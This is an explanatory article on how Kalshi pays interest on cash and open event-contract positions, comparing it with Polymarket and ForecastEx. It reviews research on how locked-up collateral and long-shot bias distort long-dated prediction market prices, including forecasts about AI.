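# Kalshi's interest on positions and the pricing of long-dated AI forecasts

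## How Kalshi pays interest on cash and open positions

Kalshi is a US exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as elections, inflation figures, the weather, football games and progress in artificial intelligence. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees futures and similar contracts, regulates it. The company was founded in 2018. It has run its exchange since November 2020 and its own clearing house, Kalshi Klear, since August 2024, according to its letter to the CFTC, *Requests for Comment on the Direct Clearing of Derivatives by Retail Participants* (2026). The clearing house holds traders' money and pays the winners. Since October 2024, Kalshi has paid interest on both the cash in customers' accounts and the value of the contracts they hold.

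The interest is small on a contract that ends next week, but it matters for questions that take years to settle. These include some of the most closely watched questions about AI, such as whether it will cause a catastrophe and when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Definitions of AGI differ, but it is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. People quote market prices on such questions as forecasts. How much trust those prices deserve depends partly on what it costs a trader to hold a position for years, and interest lowers that cost.

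### Event contracts and collateral

An event contract has a Yes side, which pays $1 if a stated event happens, and a No side, which pays $1 if it does not. The losing side pays nothing. If Yes trades at 20 cents, the exchange pairs the buyer of a Yes with someone willing to pay 80 cents for a No, and the two payments make up the dollar that one of them will collect. Kalshi gives the same explanation in its help centre, using prices of 70 and 30 cents.

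Each buyer therefore pays their maximum possible loss upfront. The clearing house holds this money as collateral until resolution, which is the decision, under the contract's written rules, on whether it pays Yes or No. A holder can sell earlier, but if the new buyer simply takes over the position, the buyer's money goes to the seller and the dollar of collateral stays with the clearing house, so money remains tied up on both sides for as long as the question is open.

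A 20-cent price is usually read as a 20% chance that the event will happen. A trader who puts the probability at q expects a Yes to pay q dollars on average, so buying Yes at 20 cents looks worthwhile if q is above 0.20, and buying No at 80 cents looks worthwhile if q is below it. Purchases on each side move the price until the two roughly balance. Economists disagree about how closely the price matches the probability, and Maresca (2026) recounts the main exchange in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* Manski showed in 2006 that if traders are indifferent to risk and hold different beliefs, the price only partly identifies their average belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz answered that prices remain informative under reasonable assumptions about risk. Under one such assumption, the price equals the traders' average belief, weighted by the money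 behind each belief.

None of this accounts for time. A trader who buys No at 80 cents and is proved right after five years gains 20 cents. In an account paying 3.5% a year, the same 80 cents would have grown to about 95 cents, without the risk. The return the trader gives up is the position's opportunity cost, which the interest is meant to offset.

### The rate and the rules

Kalshi launched the programme on 10 October 2024 with a post titled *Great deal. Bad graphic design*. It offered 4.05% a year on both cash and open positions and told customers that the rate would move with the Federal Reserve's. The rate fell over the next year or so. Kalshi advertised 3.75% in an undated description of its clearing house, and by 13 December 2025 its help centre listed 3.25%. Ed Kaim, who runs a trading-tools company, also found a rate of 3.25% when he compared platforms in 2026 in Quantcha's *How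 the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem*. By 4 December 2026 Kalshi was paying 3.50%.

In its current terms, Kalshi no longer mentions the Federal Reserve. It describes the interest rate as variable and reserves the right to change it at any time. This is a limitation for long-term traders, because someone buying a contract that resolves in 2031 knows only the current rate, whereas a five-year Treasury note would fix their yield for the full term.

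The calculation itself is simple. At midnight Eastern time Kalshi adds up each customer's cash and open positions, valuing the positions at their last traded prices, and one day's interest accrues on the total. It pays out monthly, normally in the first week of the following month. To qualify, a customer must be in the United States or its territories and must have held an average of at least $250 over the month, counting cash and positions together. (At 3.50%, $250 earns $8.75 a year, so the threshold shuts out only very small sums.)

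Kalshi also advertises a 7% rate, which can mislead because event contracts earn the standard rate. The 7% rate applies to perpetual futures, a separate product that tracks the price of an asset such as bitcoin or gold and has no expiry date. The offer ends once Kalshi has paid out $7 million under it.

### Interest on marked value

Kalshi pays interest on a position's marked value, which is its current value at the last traded price, rather than on what the trader paid. Kalshi is therefore slightly imprecise when it tells customers that they earn interest on "the underlying collateral" of their positions.

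In Maresca's example, a trader buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents, for $500, and the price then drops to 25 cents. From that point the trader earns interest on $250, so at the current rate the interest falls from $17.50 a year to $8.75.

The interest that the Yes holder loses goes to the No holder. Whoever holds the matching 1,000 No contracts also paid $500, and those contracts are now worth $750, which earns $26.25 a year. Together the two sides still earn $35, or 3.50% on the $1,000 that the clearing house holds. This holds at any price because a Yes and a No always add up to a dollar. Interest on marked value therefore equals interest on collateral for the pair as a whole, though the two can differ for an individual trader.

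Maresca counts this as a drawback compared with a Treasury bill, which pays interest on the sum invested and then returns it. The comparison is fair about risk, since the contract holder can lose everything and earns less interest as the contract's price falls. But marked value seems to be the right base for measuring opportunity cost. By holding the contract, the trader in the example gives up only the $250 she could get by selling today. The other $250 is gone, so she couldn't earn interest on it elsewhere. The rule is more awkward for a trader who expects the market to stay wrong for years, because she earns the least interest when she thinks the contract is most underpriced.

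Last traded prices can also be out of date in a market where days pass between trades, but this has little effect on the interest paid. If the last traded price is off by 5 cents, the interest on 1,000 contracts is off by $1.75 over a full year.

### Polymarket and ForecastEx

ForecastEx, a smaller US exchange owned by the broker Interactive Brokers, paid interest on positions before Kalshi did. It opened on 1 August 2024, ten weeks before Kalshi's announcement, and paid holders from the start. In its launch notice, ForecastEx (2024) promised to distribute all the income it earns on collateral as "incentive coupons". Much like Kalshi's interest, these accrue daily on the closing market value of contracts and are paid monthly. ForecastEx pays the coupons to its member brokers, and it expected some of them to pass on only part to customers. Interactive Brokers was advertising a rate of 4.33%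 to its own customers on 4 October 2024, and by August 2026 its rate was 3.13%. ForecastEx also builds a one-cent fee into every pair of contracts, which at 3.13% uses up roughly the first four months of interest.

Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, runs its markets on a blockchain and began paying rewards on positions later and more selectively. It introduced a 4% annual "holding reward" in September 2025, according to Digital Money Box's *Polymarket Lures Bettors With Highest 4% Yield Amid Kalshi's Weekly Volume Surge*. Polymarket samples each position at a random moment every hour and values it at the mid-price, halfway between the best offers to buy and sell. In its worked example, a trader with 30,000 Yes shares at 53 cents and 10,000 No shares at 45 cents has positions worth $20,400 and earns a little over 9 cents an hour, or $816 over a year.

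The larger difference is in which markets are eligible. Polymarket's published list has thirteen, all political or geopolitical, such as the 2028 presidential election and whether Vladimir Putin leaves office before 2027. None are about AI, so a trader holding a long-dated AI position would have earned nothing on Polymarket while waiting, but the standard rate on Kalshi. Polymarket says it makes these payments to keep long-term prices accurate, whereas Kalshi mostly talks about the benefit to customers.

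### Where the money comes from

In the December 2025 version of its help centre, Kalshi said that it "passes on" the interest it receives from its banking partners, and that it pays customers once the banks have paid it. A dollar of customers' money backs every pair of contracts, so this interest can in principle fund the payments indefinitely. Polymarket's reward is less secure because it is a subsidy from the company's own treasury. Polymarket reserves the right to cap the total and could decide to spend the money on something else.

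Kalshi does not say whether it passes on all of the interest the banks pay or only part. Its letter to the CFTC mentions limits on how the clearing house may invest members' funds but gives no figure for the income. Some balances, such as those under $250 or those of customers abroad, earn their owners no interest. The banks presumably pay interest on that money too, but Kalshi's terms don't specify who receives it.

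ForecastEx promises to distribute all the interest, but comparing its rates with Kalshi's doesn't show much about whether Kalshi keeps a share. In October 2024, ForecastEx holders earned 0.28 percentage points more than Kalshi's. By mid-2026 the order had reversed. Kalshi's *Your perpetuals margin account* listed a rate of about 3.25% in June for money held against perpetual futures, slightly above the ForecastEx coupon in August. Differences of this size could come from the banks, the brokers' share or a cut that Kalshi takes.

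It is also unclear whether people who trade Kalshi's contracts through a broker receive the interest. Kalshi opened its exchange to brokers in January 2025, but its interest terms describe only balances in a Kalshi account. Interactive Brokers now offers both Kalshi and ForecastEx contracts, and Legal Sports Report's *Interactive Brokers Prediction Markets Review* mentions an interest-like payment only for the ForecastEx ones. That is weak evidence that the broker's customers receive no interest on Kalshi positions. Anyone planning to hold one for years may want to ask the broker first.

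### Are the markets still zero-sum?

In the 2024 announcement Kalshi drew a bold conclusion: because customers now earn while they trade, "prediction markets are no longer a zero-sum game."

This is correct in a narrow accounting sense. Two traders put in a dollar between them and, after a year at 3.50%, take out $1.035. But the extra 3.5 cents is interest, and they could have earned about as much from a savings account or a Treasury bill without betting against each other. The bet itself only moves money from the loser to the winner, and Kalshi takes a transaction fee.

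It would be more accurate to say that long-dated contracts used to lose money for the two sides combined and now nearly break even. Measured against Kaim's benchmark, a Treasury return of 4.384%, the holders of a pair of contracts, one on each side, forgo about 4.4 cents a year if they earn no interest. At 3.25%, Kalshi's rate when he wrote, they forgo about 1.1 cents, so interest offset roughly three quarters of the loss, before fees. It offsets a smaller share for someone who would otherwise invest in the stock market.

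A better argument that these markets can leave both sides better off is that some traders are hedging. Kalshi's help centre gives the example of a person who plans a trip to Chicago for a game and worries that bad weather will cancel it. A contract that pays out if that happens works as insurance, so the traveller may reasonably pay a little more than its average payout, which leaves a profit for the seller. This benefit doesn't depend on interest and was equally available before October 2024.

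### Trading on margin

Interest compensates traders for money they have locked up, and margin trading would let them lock up less. Under the present rules, 1,000 No contracts at 80 cents tie up $800. If the clearing house required a quarter of that as margin, the trader would post $200 and could keep the other $600 in bonds or shares. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, has complained that a $100 hedge currently requires $100 in the clearing house, which he called "too expensive for an institution" (Chepkova, 2026, *Kalshi Pushes Prediction Markets Into Derivatives Territory With Margin Plans*).

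The saving would come with risks for traders and the clearing house. Kalshi already uses margin on its perpetual futures. Its *How margin works* describes two thresholds, an initial margin to open a position and a lower maintenance margin to keep it. A trader whose balance falls below the maintenance margin has to add money or risk losing the position, so someone with a ten-year view could be right about the outcome and still be forced out in year three. Full collateral prevents this. It also protects the clearing house, because traders can never owe it more than the collateral it already holds. With margin they could, since a single piece of news can send an event contract from 80 cents to nearly nothing before anyone has time to add money.

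Margin trading on event contracts has apparently not begun. In March 2026 the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body, registered a Kalshi affiliate, Kinetic Markets, as a broker that may offer margin, but the exchange still needed the CFTC's consent. In May, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the CFTC's chairman, urging him to prohibit margin on all event contracts, particularly for retail customers. Kalshi applied in September. Hoffman (2026) reported in *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds* that the request leaves out sports, culture and "mentions" (bets on whether a speaker will use a certain word). Tupikova (2026) wrote in *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin* that only a few large traders would be eligible, and only on some contracts. Kalshi's help centre lists AI questions under technology, which is not one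 of the excluded groups, but the proposal may still not cover them. No decision had been reported by early December 2026.

Traders could also post collateral that already earns a return. Srinivasan (2026) reports in *Kalshi Klear to accept US Treasuries as initial margin* that the clearing house set up a framework for accepting Treasuries in November 2026. A trader who posts Treasuries keeps the yield and so has much less need for interest from Kalshi. Srinivasan connects the plan with an expansion of perpetual futures, and holders of event contracts still have to post cash.

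## How tied-up money distorts distant prices, and how much interest corrects

When Kalshi announced its interest payments in 2024, the post *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate*, on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, used one of the exchange's contracts to explain why they mattered. The contract paid $1 if electric vehicles had more than 20% of the market in 2030, and it traded at 89 cents. A trader who knew for certain that it would pay could turn 89 cents into a dollar by buying it, but five-year US government bonds yielding 4% would turn the same 89 cents into more than $1.08. She would buy the bonds instead, so the contract's price would not reflect what she knew.

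At a 4% yield, a dollar in five years is worth about 82 cents today. If Kalshi paid no interest on positions, a trader who could earn that yield elsewhere would pay at most that much for a contract she knew would pay $1 in five years.

### The no-trade band

The same comparison works for any belief. Suppose a trader thinks an event has probability q and could earn r a year elsewhere for the T years until resolution. Each dollar invested elsewhere would then grow to R = (1 + r)^T.

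A Yes contract costs p and pays q on average, where q is the trader's probability of Yes. The same money would grow to pR elsewhere, so Yes is worth buying only if p is below q/R. A No contract costs 1 − p and pays 1 − q on average, so it is worth buying only if p is above 1 − (1 − q)/R. Between those two prices, the trader does better by buying neither. This no-trade band is 1 − 1/R wide for any q.

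However, the belief can sit at very different points within the band. For q = 50%, r = 4% and T = 5, the band runs from about 41 to 59 cents, with equal room for error on each side. For q = 2%, it runs from about 1.6 to 19.5 cents, so nearly all the room for error is above the true probability. A trader who is sure that the chance is 2% would not bet against a price of 15 cents, because a No would cost 85 cents and pay 98 cents on average, whereas the same 85 cents in the bond would return $1.03.

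If positions earn interest at a rate of k a year, the trader gives up only the difference between r and k, so the band narrows. R becomes ((1 + r)/(1 + k))^T. The table shows the result for a trader who believes the probability is 2%, with five years to resolution.

| Alternative investment | Interest on the position | Prices at which the trader buys neither side |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds at 4% | None | 1.6 to 19.5 cents |
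| Bonds at 4% | 3.5% | 2.0 to 4.3 cents |
| Shares at 10% | None | 1.2 to 39.1 cents |
| Shares at 10% | 3.5% | 1.5 to 27.7 cents |

Interest at Kalshi's current rate removes most of the distortion from tied-up money for someone who would otherwise hold bonds, but less than a third of it for someone who would otherwise hold shares.

These figures ignore fees and risk aversion, hold the interest rate fixed for five years, and assume that traders reinvest each interest payment in the same contract. For a trader who took the interest as cash, the band would reach slightly under 5 cents instead of 4.3. Ignoring risk matters most for the shares. Part of their 10% return compensates investors for the chance of a crash, and a trader who accounts for that would require a lower return from the contract, so the 28-cent figure is probably an upper estimate.

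The band also shows only which errors a trader would leave uncorrected. If everyone in a market put the probability at 2%, no one would want to trade at any price from 1.6 to 19.5 cents. Prices do sometimes seem to drift to the top of the band. Economist Writing Every Day mentions that 2024 candidates with no real chance, such as Hillary Clinton, traded at 4 or 5 cents early in the campaign. For an impossible event a year away, the band runs from zero to 3.8 cents if bonds pay 4%, and to 4.8 cents if they pay 5%.

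### Why the errors lean toward 50%

Antweiler's *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (2012) attributes the lean to the different sums the two sides put at risk. Suppose an event has a true probability of 20%. If Yes trades at 18 cents, a buyer expects to gain 2 cents on 18, a return of 11%. If Yes trades at 22 cents, the error is the same size, but a trader must pay 78 cents for a No to correct it, and the expected return is only 2.6%. If the event is a year away and bonds yield 4%, traders will correct the price of 18 cents but not the price of 22. Above 50 cents, Yes is the more expensive side, so traders leave underpriced favourites uncorrected.

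Antweiler's remedy went further than Kalshi's. He proposed that the exchange invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio, with returns that reflect each trader's appetite for risk. That would also help traders who would otherwise hold shares, but it would expose the collateral to market losses.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, reached a similar conclusion by asking which traders drop out. In their model, traders disagree about the probability, and each has a fixed budget and no aversion to risk. Suppose Yes trades at 80 cents and money elsewhere would grow by 10% before resolution. Traders will then buy Yes only if they think the probability is above 88%, which is 8 points above the price, but they will buy No if they think it is below 78%, which is only 2 points below the price.

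Whether this moves the price depends on how many people hold beliefs near it. Even with no wait for the payout, the price in this kind of model is between the median belief and 50%. So when the price is 80 cents, beliefs usually cluster slightly above it, which is also where the wait stops a wider range of people from trading. More potential buyers than sellers drop out, and the price falls. At 20 cents, the same process raises the price.

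Page and Clemen tested this on Intrade, an exchange that has since closed. Their data cover 1,787 markets that opened between 2002 and 2007, with more than 500,000 transactions. Contracts trading at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and contracts trading at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. This bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained.

Maresca puts the bias beyond 100 days at 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. Page and Clemen show the bias beyond 100 days in charts, and their printed figures for all horizons combined imply gaps of 4.7 and 7.4 points. The upper end of Maresca's range therefore deserves some caution.

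Even the smaller gaps look too large for bond yields to explain. Someone who bought No at 80 cents and won 84.7% of the time would have gained about 6%, or about 11% a year if the contract had 200 days left. Buying Yes at 80 cents would have returned roughly 17% a year on the same assumption. Page and Clemen also tested a crude strategy on the later half of their data, buying every contract priced above 50 cents and selling every contract priced below. It returned 9.55% on average, and the gain disappeared only at a discount rate of around 25%.

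Either Intrade's traders wanted far more than a bond yield, or something besides opportunity cost distorted prices. Page and Clemen suggest that skilled traders may have had better uses for their money, since five successive trades at 2% each would earn more than 10%. Alternatively, traders may have known less about distant events. That might have led them to disagree more, and in Page and Clemen's model disagreement pulls prices toward 50% even when waiting costs nothing. Ignorance alone wouldn't produce this bias, because events priced at 20 cents could still happen 20% of the time.

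Intrade paid a bank rate of interest on balances above $20,000, and Page and Clemen still found the long-horizon bias. This is somewhat discouraging for Kalshi's policy, but the test is imperfect because Intrade's smaller traders earned no interest, whereas Kalshi's threshold is only $250.

### A simulated test of interest

When Maresca wrote in February 2026, no market lasting more than about 18 months had both opened and resolved since Kalshi began paying interest. Maresca therefore used OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 to simulate traders for the test.

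Each session had ten traders, who started with $10,000 each. Maresca told half of them that they had a high tolerance for risk and half that they had a medium one. Cautious traders hardly took part in the pilot runs, so Maresca dropped them. The event had a true probability of either 5% or 95%, which the traders didn't know. Each trader saw the results of 200 random draws at that probability, for example that 12 had come up Yes. They then traded for ten rounds and afterwards divided their remaining cash between a safe asset and a risky one.

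Maresca varied whether the event resolved in four days or two years, and whether positions earned interest at the safe rate or earned nothing. Over two years the safe asset returned 8% and the risky one 20% on average, while over four days both returned almost nothing. Every trader received the same quality of information at both horizons, so any difference between the horizons had to come from the longer wait. Maresca ran 100 sessions of each of the four combinations.

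| Setting | Error in final price | Share of wealth in the market | Final bid-ask spread | Trading volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 2.0 points | 74.9% | 1.3 cents | $135,239 |
| Two years, no interest | 2.8 points | 16.9% | 2.7 cents | $120,057 |
| Four days, interest | 2.0 points | 74.4% | 1.1 cents | $143,590 |
| Two years, interest | 2.1 points | 61.6% | 2.3 cents | $157,395 |

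Without interest, the longer horizon added 0.72 percentage points to the pricing error. With interest it added only 0.12, an 83% reduction, which is Maresca's headline figure. Interest also brought most of the money back, raising the share of wealth in the market from 17% to 62%. It did less for the bid-ask spread, the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, which stayed about a cent wider than in the four-day markets.

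The horizon effect in the experiment was surprisingly small. Maresca extended Antweiler's model to match the experiment's set-up, and the extended model predicts that an event with a true probability of 5% would trade at about 11.5 cents, a bias of roughly 6 points. Maresca suggests that earlier field studies overstated the bias because distant events are also more uncertain. That may partly explain the Intrade results, but it can't explain the gap between the simulation and a model built for the same set-up. Either the model exaggerates the effect of opportunity cost on prices, or traders in the simulation responded to it less than the model assumes. They chose their outside investments only after trading had ended, so they may have thought less about those returns while trading.

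The 83% figure is also very imprecise. Based on the reported significance level, interest could plausibly have removed anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.1 points of error. When Maresca used the mid-price instead of the last trade, the horizon effect in the final round shrank to 0.40 points and was no longer statistically significant, so there was no clear error for interest to correct.

The effect on participation is much better established, and it may matter more. Maresca cites research by Rasooly and Rozzi suggesting that thin markets are easier to manipulate. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) analyzed several thousand Kalshi and Polymarket questions with some practical use and found that higher trading volume went with better accuracy in markets lasting 90 days or more, but found no significant relationship in shorter markets. The correlation may not be causal, since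 popular questions may be easier to forecast.

The experiment leaves out much of what happens on Kalshi. Its traders faced one market at a time, while real traders choose among thousands, many of which resolve within days and free the money for another bet. None of the simulated traders bet for fun. The interest rate was fixed and exactly matched the safe return. Two years is also short compared with the horizon of some AI questions, so extrapolating from the experiment to a ten-year contract would be risky.

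### Evidence from real markets

No one appears to have published a direct test of Kalshi's October 2024 change. The closest later evidence is *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026), which studied Polymarket contracts that were almost certain to pay. One of them, a No on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, traded at around 96 cents for months. Traders probably wanted a return of about 4% for tying up their money, since few can have thought the event had a 4% chance of happening.

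Gebele and Matthes tried to separate the cost of waiting from doubt about the outcome. They looked for contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven straight days, and excluded those that later reversed sharply. They took the highest prices at each distance from settlement, assuming these reflected the least doubt, and calculated the annual return a buyer would earn by waiting. The average was between 3.1% and 6.9%, depending on how strictly they defined "highest". That is much closer to a bond yield than the returns implied by the Intrade data were.

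Among contracts at 90 cents or more, prices fell short of the eventual payout by about 1.7 cents more for every extra 100 days. Correcting prices for the estimated cost of waiting removed 48% to 88% of this pattern. The upper figure depends on the least strict definition, which may count some real doubt as a cost of waiting, so the lower figure seems safer to rely on.

A feature of some Polymarket events provides further evidence that tied-up money distorts prices. If three candidates are running, a No on A and a No on B together pay at least $1, and $2 if C wins. Polymarket lets the holder swap that pair for $1 in cash and a Yes on C, which frees much of the collateral early. Near-certain contracts traded closer to $1 in events with this feature, and they were closest in events with many outcomes, where the swap frees the most money. A platform could therefore reduce the distortion without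 paying interest, though only on questions with several competing outcomes.

Gebele and Matthes also compared Polymarket with Kalshi. Near-certain contracts stayed closer to $1 on Kalshi, and their prices fell less with more time left until settlement, as expected if interest reduces the distortion. But the two exchanges also have different users, fees and questions, and Gebele and Matthes do not claim that interest caused the difference.

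Paying interest on only some contracts, as Polymarket does, could worsen the distortion in the others. A trader who holds both Yes and No in an eligible market earns 4% with almost no risk from the outcome, and may then demand a higher return before buying contracts that don't pay interest. Gebele and Matthes do not yet see clear signs of this in the data. Kalshi largely avoids the problem because it pays interest on every event contract.

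Kalshi's prices still lean toward 50% at longer horizons. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) uses trades from July 2021 to December 2025 to estimate how far prices would have to move away from 50% to match what happened. A value of 1 means no adjustment is needed. The average was 0.99 in the last hour before a market closed and 1.32 when more than a month remained. Taken alone, a value of 1.32 means that a 20-cent contract pays out about 14% of the time, and an 80-cent contract about 86%.

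Le's data mix the years before and after Kalshi began paying interest, so they cannot show whether the bias has shrunk. They do suggest that opportunity cost was never its only cause. Even without interest on positions, a trader who could earn 4% on a bond would still correct an error of that size in a No priced at 80 cents, unless the contract was almost two years from resolving. Yet Le's figure was 1.74, well above the average, for sports contracts more than a month from closing, most of which presumably settle within a season.

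## Why unlikely outcomes stay overpriced even when interest is paid

Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi takes bets on whether bitcoin will rise over the next fifteen minutes and that Polymarket has a five-minute version. At 3.5% a year, a dollar held for fifteen minutes earns about a ten-thousandth of a cent. If tied-up money were the only reason unlikely outcomes trade too high, they would not be overpriced in such short bets.

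Racetrack bettors have long overpaid for outsiders and underpaid for favourites, even though they learn the result within minutes and so lose almost no interest. Economists call this long-shot bias. In a market, it means that prices are too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones, compared with how often those outcomes occur.

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) found the same pattern in 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using the final price and the prices on up to ten days before it. Many of these contracts were open for only about a day, such as those on the next day's high temperature. The bias was about as strong in the last trades before closing as ten days earlier. If it came from having to wait for the payout, it should shrink as the wait gets shorter.

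The overpricing does fade in some short-lived markets. Qiu and Qiu (2026) studied daily temperature contracts for ten cities in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*. Long shots were overpriced by about 0.9 cents two days before the day's peak temperature and slightly underpriced in the last three to nine hours. Two days of lost interest is worth far less than 0.9 cents, so the change probably came from better weather information.

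### Why people overpay for long shots

One explanation is that some people enjoy a small chance of a large payoff and accept a poor average return to get it, as lottery players do. Another is that people overestimate small probabilities, so a 2% chance feels more like 5%. Either explanation could produce the same betting odds on a racehorse.

Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, tested the two theories against each other using more complicated bets. In an exacta the bettor picks the first two horses in order, in a quinella the first two in either order, and in a trifecta the first three in order. They checked whether each theory's explanation of bets on the winner also held for these combinations. The evidence favoured misjudged probabilities.

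A third explanation requires only that traders disagree. Even if they are right on average, the people who buy an unlikely outcome are the ones who most overestimate it. Bürgi and colleagues built a model of this for Kalshi, where every trade has a maker, who posts an offer, and a taker, who accepts it. In the model, traders with extreme beliefs become takers because they don't want to risk missing the trade.

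Disagreement alone didn't fit the data. It implied that makers would profit at every price, and most on cheap contracts, but makers who bought cheap contracts lost money. To match the results, Bürgi and colleagues had to assume that the average belief was also wrong, shifted 6% to 12% of the way from the true probability to 50%. With a 9% shift, traders would on average give an event with a true probability of 2% about a 6.3% chance.

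### Losses on Kalshi

Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money after fees, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small positive return. The losses are much larger than the gains because a pricing error of a few cents is a large share of a low price. In an example from Bürgi and colleagues, a 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses 40% on average, while a 95-cent contract that wins 98% of the time gains only 3.1%.

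Takers lost 31.46% on the average contract, and makers lost 9.64%. Makers got better prices, paid no fees in this period, and bought fewer of the cheapest contracts. Makers who paid 50 cents or more earned 2.6%. These averages weight every contract equally, regardless of how much traders spent on it. In dollars, one side's losses equal the other side's gains, apart from fees.

The 60% figure may overstate what a typical long-shot buyer loses. Jonathan Becker's *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets* analysed 72.1 million Kalshi trades from 2021 to 2025 and found that contracts priced at 5 cents won 4.18% of the time, a loss of about 16% before fees. Part of the gap arises because the 60% figure covers contracts priced from 1 to 10 cents, and buyers lose the largest share of their money on the cheapest ones.

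Bürgi and colleagues give several reasons why professional investors might not buy the underpriced favourites, and interest changes none of them. Few Kalshi markets were large enough to absorb much money. In one inflation market, only $33.60 of Yes contracts was on offer at the best price. The returns were also very uneven, with a standard deviation of 33% against the makers' average gain of 2.6%. And investors may not have known about the pattern until recently.

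### Did interest weaken the bias?

Kalshi began paying interest in October 2024, so the sample covers a few months of the new policy. Bürgi and colleagues report some evidence that the bias was weaker in 2025. The table shows the gap between average payout and price for a cheap Yes contract and an expensive one, calculated from their yearly regressions.

| Year | Yes at 5 cents: payout minus price | Yes at 95 cents: payout minus price |
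|---|---|---|
| 2021 | −1.4 cents | +2.2 cents |
| 2022 | −1.5 cents | +0.6 cents |
| 2023 | −1.4 cents | +1.9 cents |
| 2024 | −1.6 cents | +2.8 cents |
| 2025 (to April) | −1.7 cents | +0.1 cents |

Pricing improved only for the expensive contracts. A 5-cent Yes was, if anything, slightly more overpriced in 2025 than before. The yearly estimates are imprecise, but they show no sign that interest made long shots less overpriced.

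Interest is also far too small to explain the change at 95 cents. At Kalshi's original rate of 4.05%, a 95-cent contract earned about a tenth of a cent over ten days, while the gap narrowed by more than 2.5 cents. The gap had been nearly as small in 2022, when Kalshi paid no interest.

Several other things changed around the same time. The presidential election took place in November 2024, and trading volume jumped in January 2025 when Kalshi began taking sports bets. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that users may have become more sophisticated. Kalshi also started charging makers fees, but only after the sample period ended.

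The 2025 figures look more like a general overpricing of Yes than long-shot bias, and other research supports this reading. Bartlett and O’Hara studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (2026). In markets about a single person or company, Yes was too expensive across the whole price range. Makers who took the other side earned 1.91 cents per contract, even after losing to better-informed traders. Becker found that a Yes bought at 1 cent lost 41% on average, while a No bought at 1 cent gained 23%.

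Some of the demand for long shots seems to come from traders who prefer to bet that something will happen. In a market on whether a rare event will occur, Yes is also the cheap side, so the preference for long shots and the preference for Yes both raise its price.

### Polymarket's long shots

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. With all the money pooled, purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 47 cents to a gain of 8.3 cents.

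The result also depends on how contracts are weighted. If every contract has equal weight, long shots lost 6.3 cents per dollar, and the interval excludes zero. If contracts are grouped by event, so that an election with twenty candidates counts once, long shots gained 4.1 cents per dollar. Long shots did worse in events with many contracts and in events where people spent the most on them.

As forecasts, long-shot prices had small errors in absolute terms. Buyers paid an average of 1.17 cents, and their pooled loss implies that these prices were about a quarter of a percentage point too high. The largest errors were in the middle of the price range. When each contract is weighted equally, those priced around 35 cents were nearly 6 points too expensive, and those around 60 cents were more than 7 points too cheap. This fits poorly with the theory that people mainly misjudge very small probabilities.

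The theory that some people simply like long shots also has limited support. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe identified the 10% of accounts with the strongest past tendency to buy them. These accounts made 26.6% of the next month's long-shot purchases, so the preference seems real and persistent. But they lost 22% on those purchases, compared with 20% for everyone else, so they weren't the main source of the losses. Experienced traders also lost money on long shots.

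Long-shot buyers lost more in the Polymarket events that let traders share collateral across outcomes. They lost 25.8 cents per dollar in those events in the pooled data, compared with 9.8 cents elsewhere. With each contract weighted equally, the losses were 7.8 and 5.9 cents. If the cost of tying up money kept long shots overpriced, buyers should have lost less where traders could share collateral.

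This counts against a simple explanation based on collateral costs, but it doesn't rule out a smaller role for them. The comparison is between different events, and those with shared collateral may attract more long-shot buyers for other reasons. Gebele and Matthes also found that near-certain contracts traded closer to $1 in events with shared collateral, which suggests that freeing collateral helps.

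### The return of Jesus Christ

Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025 opened in March of that year. The price of Yes reached 5 cents within days and then steadied at around 3. Eric Neyman discussed the price in *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong.

Nobody pushed the price down to 1 cent because the profit was too small to justify the wait. Neyman calculated that doing so would have required locking up over $1 million until the end of the year to earn about $13,000. PBS's *What Prediction Markets Don't Want You to Know* reports that insiders call the contract the "Jesus bond", because a bet on No pays about as much as a US Treasury.

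Neyman doubted that the people buying Yes were believers, jokers or people hoping for a mistaken resolution. He preferred a theory from Jesse Richardson, a friend who trades on Polymarket, that Yes buyers expected No holders to need cash later. For example, a No holder who paid 97 cents might see a much better bet in November and sell her No for 95 cents to free the money. Someone who bought Yes at 3 cents could then sell it for 5.

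In late October 2024, Yes contracts on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky, a safe Republican state, traded at about 0.3 cents. On election day the price rose to about 1.5 cents as traders sold their No contracts to bet on other races. Anyone who had bought at 0.3 cents could have sold for five times what they paid, even if they thought Harris had no chance of winning the state.

One commenter on Neyman's post objected that a Yes should lose value as the year passes. A No bought for 97 cents in December would return about 3% in a month, or 44% annualized, so other traders should rush to buy it. The Yes buyer therefore needs the shortage of cash to come early enough and be large enough. Another commenter pointed out that Polymarket rewards people for posting offers, and that they must post on both sides to qualify in very lopsided markets. Some of the bids for Yes may have come from traders collecting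 these rewards.

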